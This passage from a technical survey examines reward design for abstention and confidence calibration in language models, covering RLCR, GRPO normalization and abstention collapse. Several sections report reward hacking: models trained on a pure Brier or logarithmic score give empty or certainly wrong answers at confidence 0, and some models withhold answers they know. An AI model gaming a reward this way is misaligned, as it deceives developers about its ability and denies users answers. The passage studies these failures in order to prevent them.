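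Most of this gap closes if the model must give its final answer in a fixed place that can contain only an answer or "I don't know". Wei and colleagues, Jha and colleagues, and Mohamadi and colleagues all use such formats. However, the model can still make false claims in the text around the final answer.

Strict checking can make a model abstain too much. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge with a rule-based verifier, the model abstained on about 96% of the CRAG questions and got none right. Simple rules often reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly. If a verifier rejects 40% of correct answers, the confidence threshold for answering at λ = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.83. If it rejects more than half, abstaining always has a higher expected reward than answering.

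### Why some runs succeed and others collapse

TruthRL's success seems to conflict with the collapse that Che and colleagues produced within ten updates. In their training mixture, answering everything lost points on average at λ = 4.5. At λ = 1, answering everything loses points only if the model is wrong more than half the time. The table lists models trained at λ = 1 and how accurate they were, before that training, on the questions they answered.

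| Model | Questions | Right among answered, before | Abstained after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Medical exam | 71% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRAG with documents | 56% | 32% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG with documents | 53% | 24% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | Medical exam | 48% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CRAG | 47% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Natural Questions | 41% | 54% (100% in one run) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CRAG | 39% | 66% |
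| Qwen2.5-7B | Natural Questions | 34% | 83% |

The models that started above 50% all abstained on less than a third of the questions, and those below 50% abstained on at least 45%. This fits Bottman and Oblomkov's rule but doesn't prove it, because a model that abstains selectively should also abstain more when the questions are harder. Most of the less accurate models didn't collapse completely either, perhaps partly because they had little to lose by answering. Even the last model in the table lost only about 0.3 points per answer at the start, compared with more than 2 in Che and colleagues' mixture.

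The results of Zhang and colleagues' experiments with fixed rewards fit the rule less well. Their fine-tuned model was right about 53% of the time, which puts its limit at λ = 1.1, yet it still answered more than half of the questions at λ = 4. The division may have kept it from collapsing, since it weakens large penalties. The model also abstained about as often at λ = 4 as at λ = 1.5, which would be expected if the division had removed most of the difference between the two settings.

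Reasoning before answering may also matter. The Llama run that collapsed on Natural Questions and TruthRL's successful runs used the same model, λ, KL penalty, learning rate and batch size. But TruthRL's models reasoned first, while Gao and colleagues' model had to answer directly in at most 64 tokens. Reasoning gives a model more chance to detect a gap in its knowledge, so an update on a hard question may affect its answers to easy ones less. The question sets also differed, so comparing these runs can't show whether the reasoning or the questions explain the different outcomes.

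Short runs make both outcomes hard to interpret. Gao and colleagues trained for one pass over 19,200 questions, about 300 batches of 64 but only 75 batches of 256. Their runs with larger batches may have avoided total abstention partly because training ended sooner. On the other hand, the λ = 10 puzzle model looked collapsed at step 80 but was fine by step 300.

A few experiments would settle most of this:

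- Train the same model on the same questions at λ = 1, 4 and 9, with and without the division. If the division is what protects models from harsh penalties, removing it should cause more collapses at 4 and 9 but change little at 1.
- Keep the easy questions fixed and vary the number of hard ones, so that answering everything goes from gaining points to losing them. Coverage on held-out easy questions should drop at the crossing if the training mixture causes the collapse.
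- Repeat Gao and colleagues' collapsed run with reasoning, changing nothing else.
- Run each condition several times for at least 1,000 updates, and measure forced-answer accuracy throughout. High forced-answer accuracy with low coverage would show that a model is withholding answers it knows.

These experiments should also include models that never learn to abstain. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares TruthRL with a model trained under a prompt that asks only for answers. A fair test would compare their error rates at the same coverage, since either model can lower its error rate by answering fewer questions.

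## Rewards that score a stated confidence

A model can answer every question and state how likely its answer is to be right, instead of learning when to abstain. The developer then chooses a cutoff and shows "I don't know" in place of any answer with a lower stated confidence. In published tests, a reward that scores both the answer and the stated confidence greatly improved calibration, with almost no loss of right answers. Dividing by the group's standard deviation can be a problem here too, because it can push the stated confidence toward 0 or 1.

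The right cutoff for a penalty λ is Chow's threshold, λ/(1 + λ). One trained model can therefore serve both a user who needs 90% reliability and one who accepts 50%, provided its stated confidence is close to q.

### Why the true probability scores best

Let s be the stated confidence. The Brier score charges (1 − s)² for a right answer and s² for a wrong one, so the average charge is

q(1 − s)² + (1 − q)s² = (s − q)² + q(1 − q).

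Only the first term depends on s, and it is smallest when s = q. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, build their method RLCR (Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards) on this score. A response earns 1 point if its answer is right, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. A right answer therefore earns 1 − (1 − s)² and a wrong one −s², for an average of

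q² − (s − q)².

The model does best by choosing the answer with the highest q and stating that q as its confidence. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and earns at most 0, so it never beats an honest attempt.

RLCR's reward is the average of a three-way reward over all answering thresholds. Suppose the developer draws a cutoff p uniformly at random between 0 and 1, shows the answer if s is above p, and treats the response as an abstention otherwise. The developer then applies the bounded reward from Wu and colleagues (1 if right, 2p − 1 for abstaining, −1 if wrong). Averaged over all cutoffs, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − s)² and a wrong one earns −s², as in RLCR. Training on RLCR's reward is therefore like training for every threshold at once.

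### RLCR against ordinary training

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 32 responses per question and no KL penalty. They also did not divide by the standard deviation. The model reasons, gives its answer, analyzes what could be wrong with it, and then states its confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

One training set had 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third came with both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third with one, and a third with neither. The other set had 15,000 math problems. The last two columns of the table average over other kinds of question sets.

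| Trained on | Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Right ranked above wrong | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Right-or-wrong, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
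| Math | No training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 0.56 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Math | Right-or-wrong | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Math | Right-or-wrong, plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 0.78 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Math | RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on the kind of question it was trained on. After right-or-wrong training on HotpotQA, the model had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what a model with 63% accuracy would get by stating full confidence every time. The trained model's confidence also distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

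The classifier is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right. On math, it matched RLCR's calibration error and ranked answers better, so RLCR's main advantage there is that it needs only one model. On unfamiliar question sets, RLCR was better on both measures.

Most of the improvement in calibration comes from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA rose only from 0.03 to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained with a right-or-wrong reward lowered its error only from 0.37 to 0.34.

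The average error on unfamiliar questions is still large, at 0.21, so a developer can't assume that answers with a stated confidence above 0.9 will be right 90% of the time. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several conflicting answers to the same question. In the direct comparison by He and colleagues, described earlier, neither RLCR nor training toward a target in the prompt was consistently better.

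### When a certain mistake scores best

The correctness term in RLCR's reward is essential. With the Brier score alone, an honest attempt at a question with q = 0.3 loses 0.21 points on average, while a response that is certain to be wrong and states a confidence of 0 loses nothing. Che and colleagues prove that, under this score, a calibrated model gains by giving worse answers and reporting the lower confidence on every question with q below 0.5.

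Suppose a correct answer earns w points before the squared error is subtracted. The average reward for an honest response is then q² + (w − 1)q, while an answer that is sure to be wrong still earns 0 if its stated confidence is 0.

| Correctness weight (w) | Honest attempt at q = 0.3 | Gain from raising q from 0 to 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (Brier score alone) | −0.21 | −0.0475 |
| 0.5 | −0.06 | −0.0225 |
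| 1 (RLCR) | 0.09 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.0525 |

Damani and colleagues prove that w = 1 is enough to give the answer most likely to be right the highest expected reward. Che and colleagues recommend a weight above 1, because at w = 1 the incentive to improve disappears as q and s approach 0. A right answer earns w − 1 + 2s more than a wrong one, so at w = 1 a model that states a confidence of 0 earns the same reward whether or not it is right. RLCR's accuracy results suggest that this seldom matters in practice, at least when the model can already solve a fair share of the questions.

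The pure Brier score does fail in practice. Damani and colleagues took a model they had already trained for correctness and continued training it with the Brier score alone. Its accuracy fell to 0% because it gave empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which earned a perfect Brier score. When they applied the same reward only to the analysis and confidence tokens, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the stated confidence was barely better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

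The logarithmic score, which gives a penalty of −log s for a right answer and −log(1 − s) for a wrong one, is also proper, but its penalty has no upper limit. Adding 1 point for correctness is therefore not enough to ensure that an honest attempt scores best. An answer that is sure to be wrong, stated with confidence 0, has a higher expected reward than an honest attempt whenever the attempt's probability q of being right is below about 0.65.

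In a small guessing game, the prompt offered the option of answering "−1 with confidence 0". A model trained on this logarithmic reward chose that option almost every time and got nothing right, while a model trained on RLCR's reward reached 34.4% accuracy. On HotpotQA, the logarithmic reward also gave the model an incentive to fail, but the model still reached 59.5%. No prompt there suggested the failing answer, and training can only reinforce responses that the model samples.

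Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this failure "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, and report that it can also arise on only some questions in ordinary datasets. They characterize the rewards that rule it out as averages of the three-way reward over some mixture of thresholds, plus a constant that is at least as large for a right answer as for a wrong one.

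### Results with a heavier correctness weight

Che and colleagues propose this approach to fix the collapse in which a model stops answering, because every response in training then provides information about whether the model can answer correctly. The slope of the expected score with respect to the stated confidence s is 2(q − s), where q is the probability that the answer is correct. This slope doesn't include the factor h(1 − h), which approaches zero as a model stops answering and keeps it from learning to answer again.

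The experiments used the question mixture that had made the models abstain on everything, with w = 2 and the same threshold of 0.818 as the cutoff. In three runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, coverage on questions the model could answer rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, coverage reached 0.98, accuracy 0.94 and the Brier score 0.05.

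These runs clearly avoided the collapse, but the evidence that they produced good confidence estimates is weaker. If the accuracy and the Brier score cover the same questions, the smaller model would have had a Brier score of 0.21 by always stating its accuracy, 0.69, as its confidence. That is slightly better than its actual score. The same calculation for the larger model gives 0.056, so its stated confidence scored only slightly better than a constant would have.

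The models also didn't state their confidence in words. Che and colleagues used a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to the network's internal activations, to read it from the model's state after the question. They say they have not tested stated confidence in their setup.

Scoring confidence at every level also matters. In a simulation with the Brier score's training signal switched off below the cutoff, the model's confidence drifted to the cutoff and stayed there. A developer who cares only about answers with confidence above 0.9 should therefore still score the confidence of the others.

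### How normalization pushes a forecast toward certainty

In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied forecasts of chance events, where even a perfect model can't know the outcome. In their first experiment, a minimal model chose one of 99 probabilities for questions in 20 categories, each with its own true rate. In the second, Qwen3-4B predicted whether switching down a gene would strongly affect a cell, with outcomes taken from laboratory experiments. Both experiments used the logarithmic score as the reward.

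| Method | Calibration error, simulated events | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

With GRPO, the minimal model ended up forecasting 0.99 for every category with a true rate above 0.5 and 0.01 for every category below it. Removing the division fixed this. Ratio clipping made no difference, even at a very tight limit. The problem would not have shown up in accuracy, which depends only on which side of 0.5 a forecast falls.

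A developer who monitors training may see less harm than the gene result suggests. GRPO's validation score began to fall early, but Bereket and Leskovec kept a late version of the model to see where its forecasts would end up.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.8 and the model forecasts 0.8. Raising the forecast slightly changes the Brier reward at a rate of +0.4 if the event happens and −1.6 if it doesn't. These rates cancel on average, since 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.2 × 1.6, so the model has no incentive to change its forecast.

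Now suppose half the forecasts in a group are 0.75 and half are 0.85. The table gives the advantage of the higher forecast.

| Outcome | Probability | Mean-centering | With division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event happens | 0.8 | +0.02 | +1 |
| Event doesn't happen | 0.2 | −0.08 | −1 |
| Average | | 0 | +0.6 |

The rewards in the group are four times as spread out when the event doesn't happen, so the division shrinks the larger loss to the same size as the smaller gain. The more frequent outcome then determines the direction of training, which favors 0.85. The same happens at any higher forecast. Once the forecasts in a group are close together, the average push is proportional to 2q − 1 whatever their values, so training keeps raising the forecast all the way to 1. The same expression appeared when the division canceled λ in groups with a single answer.

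The calculation above follows Bereket and Leskovec's general formula, which divides each outcome's part of the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome. Their own example uses a true probability of 0.7 and the logarithmic score. They also estimated the advantages under the Brier score and found the same bias, but they trained models only on the logarithmic score.

*AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. In large groups, the division in effect replaces each outcome's true probability with one proportional to that probability divided by the standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome. For the event with q = 0.8, this gives a target of about 0.94. By the time the forecasts reach 0.94, the standard deviations have changed and the target has risen to about 0.98. With several outcomes,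 the division can also flatten a forecast or shift probability between outcomes.

They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, to search news articles and forecast real events. Keeping the division worsened the probability scores but left top-choice accuracy largely unchanged. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) had warned that the division encourages overconfident forecasts, and Damani and colleagues cite that work as their reason for leaving the division out of RLCR.

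### When the responses share one outcome

The argument applies only when every forecast in a group is scored against the same outcome, as is always the case when a model predicts a single event. In question answering, responses to the same question can give different answers, some right and some wrong. In large groups of such responses, the standard deviation barely depends on any one response, so dividing by it changes the size of the update but not the best confidence to state.

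The problem returns on questions where the model always gives the same answer, because then all the responses are right or all are wrong. Suppose a model answers a set of obscure questions consistently, and 80% of its answers are correct. If it can't tell which ones are wrong, it should state a confidence of 0.8 for all of them. Training with the division pushes that confidence toward 1.

Some methods create this situation on purpose by generating the answer first and then training only the confidence. Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, using GRPO with two different rewards. The first was the Brier score against whether the fixed answer was right. The second compared the stated uncertainty with a target calculated in advance from how much the model's sampled answers varied.

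On factual questions like those in training, calibration error was 15.7% with the Brier score and 7.2% with the calculated target. On grade-school math, it was 33.3% with the Brier score and 3.15% with the calculated target. Jenane and colleagues credit the finer detail of their targets. If they used GRPO in its standard form, its division by the group's standard deviation could explain part of the gap. Under the Brier score, all the responses in a group share one right-or-wrong outcome, which is the case where the division does harm. The calculated target doesn't vary by chance from one visit to a question to the next, so the division has no rare large losses to shrink. Rerunning the Brier version without the division would show whether it contributes to the gap.

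### Models that start out always confident

A model also has to sample the confidence it states, and most models sample very few values. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* examined three models before any confidence training. The models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they gave high values to wrong answers too.

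The paper proves that the expected push on each confidence value is proportional to the probability of sampling it. Suppose the true probability is 0.6, and a model states 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.6 in the rest. The expected push toward 0.6 is about 25 times weaker than if the model stated both values equally often. So a model that states its confidence in words has the saturation problem that Che and colleagues avoided with a probe.

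When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its calibration error fell, but its confidence didn't get better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The trained model's success rate was 39.1% lower on one math test than on another, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. The researchers describe GRPO as dividing by the standard deviation of rewards, and this division may have added to the overconfidence on questions where the model's answers agreed. Damani and colleagues, who left the division out, saw a small improvement with the same model. Qwen3-8B's ranking score on HotpotQA rose from 0.53 to 0.58, while Qwen2.5-7B's rose from 0.54 to 0.69.

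Fine-tuning before reinforcement learning can give the model a wider range of confidence values to start from. The paper's method, CalibSFT, samples 50 responses to each question and assigns each one a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that response's own result (1 or 0). If the model solves a question 60% of the time, correct responses get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones get 0.3, so the average across all responses is still 0.6. The method then trains the model on equal numbers of responses for each target value. The model learns to state confidence from all of these responses but learns reasoning only from the correct ones, so it doesn't learn to imitate mistakes.

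Over 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement-learning methods, starting from CalibSFT improved calibration and the ranking of answers, while accuracy stayed similar. But such a stage can also lower accuracy. Damani and colleagues fine-tuned their math model on 500 written analyses before RLCR. This raised its ranking score from 0.67 to 0.78 but lowered its accuracy on other kinds of questions from 50.9% to 43.8%. The model often found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt brought that accuracy back up to 49.8%.

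### Coarse confidence values

Models tend to state their confidence in round numbers. Tan and colleagues prove that, under a suitable reward and mild assumptions, a model that can state only certain values does best by choosing one of the two nearest to q. If the allowed values are 0.1 apart and q = 0.83, the model should state 0.8. Under the Brier score, it then loses only 0.0009 points on average compared with stating 0.83.

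Rounding does more harm when penalties are harsh. At λ = 99 the threshold is 0.99, and a model that states its confidence in steps of 0.1 can't distinguish an answer that is 96% likely to be right from one that is 99.9% likely. The Brier score also gives it little incentive to learn the difference. Stating 0.99 when q is 0.95 lowers the training reward by 0.0016 points, but showing that answer at λ = 99 loses 4 points on average.

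A different proper score can put more weight on high thresholds. One that Tan and colleagues test gives s for a right answer and s + log(1 − s) for a wrong one. Under this score, the same overstatement, 0.99 for a true 0.95, lowers the expected reward by about 0.04 points, 25 times as much as under the Brier score. The drawback is a tendency toward underconfidence, which they also saw when they compared this reward with others in experiments.

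Averaging can produce finer-grained confidence values without new training. Damani and colleagues sampled several analyses of the same answer and averaged the resulting confidences, which improved the Brier score modestly. Averaging can't help when a model nearly always states the same number.

### Confidence as a sign of commitment

A more basic objection is that stated confidence may not be an estimate of correctness at all. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, asked eight models to answer questions and rate their confidence, without mentioning abstention. Later, each model saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or say "I don't know."

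Stated confidence predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. The difference averaged 0.16, on a ranking scale where 0.5 is chance, over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. The average difference was close to zero for the probabilities the models assigned to their answer tokens. In one extreme case, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 out of 100 to more than 98% of its answers on a set of exam questions.

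Stated confidence would predict abstention somewhat better than correctness even if it were an honest but noisy estimate, because a model that abstains below a cutoff bases that choice on the estimate itself. Kumaran tested this explanation in the four models that answered without reasoning, by removing the part of stated confidence that the token probabilities could account for. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median score of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance, with a score of 0.49. This suggests that stated confidence includes a readiness to stand by an answer that has little to do with whether the answer is right.

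If so, a cutoff on stated confidence would partly reproduce the model's own habit of committing or abstaining that a developer hoped to replace. Training can change this to some extent. On HotpotQA, RLCR made stated confidence a better guide to correctness, while training with a right-or-wrong reward made it a worse one. Kumaran tested existing models, so it is unknown whether a reward like RLCR's also narrows the gap between commitment and correctness.

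For models that answer directly, token probabilities are an alternative to stated confidence. In Kumaran's tests, they scored 0.62 to 0.80 at ranking right answers above wrong ones, while stated confidence scored 0.51 to 0.68. In models that reason first, however, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons.

A model can also be well calibrated without its stated confidence matching its own uncertainty. For example, a model that always states its overall accuracy as its confidence looks calibrated even if its sampled answers agree on some questions and vary widely on others. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) therefore reward a model for stating a confidence that matches how consistent its sampled answers are, with smaller rewards for correctness and ordinary calibration.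 They too dropped the division by the standard deviation, because training worked better without it.
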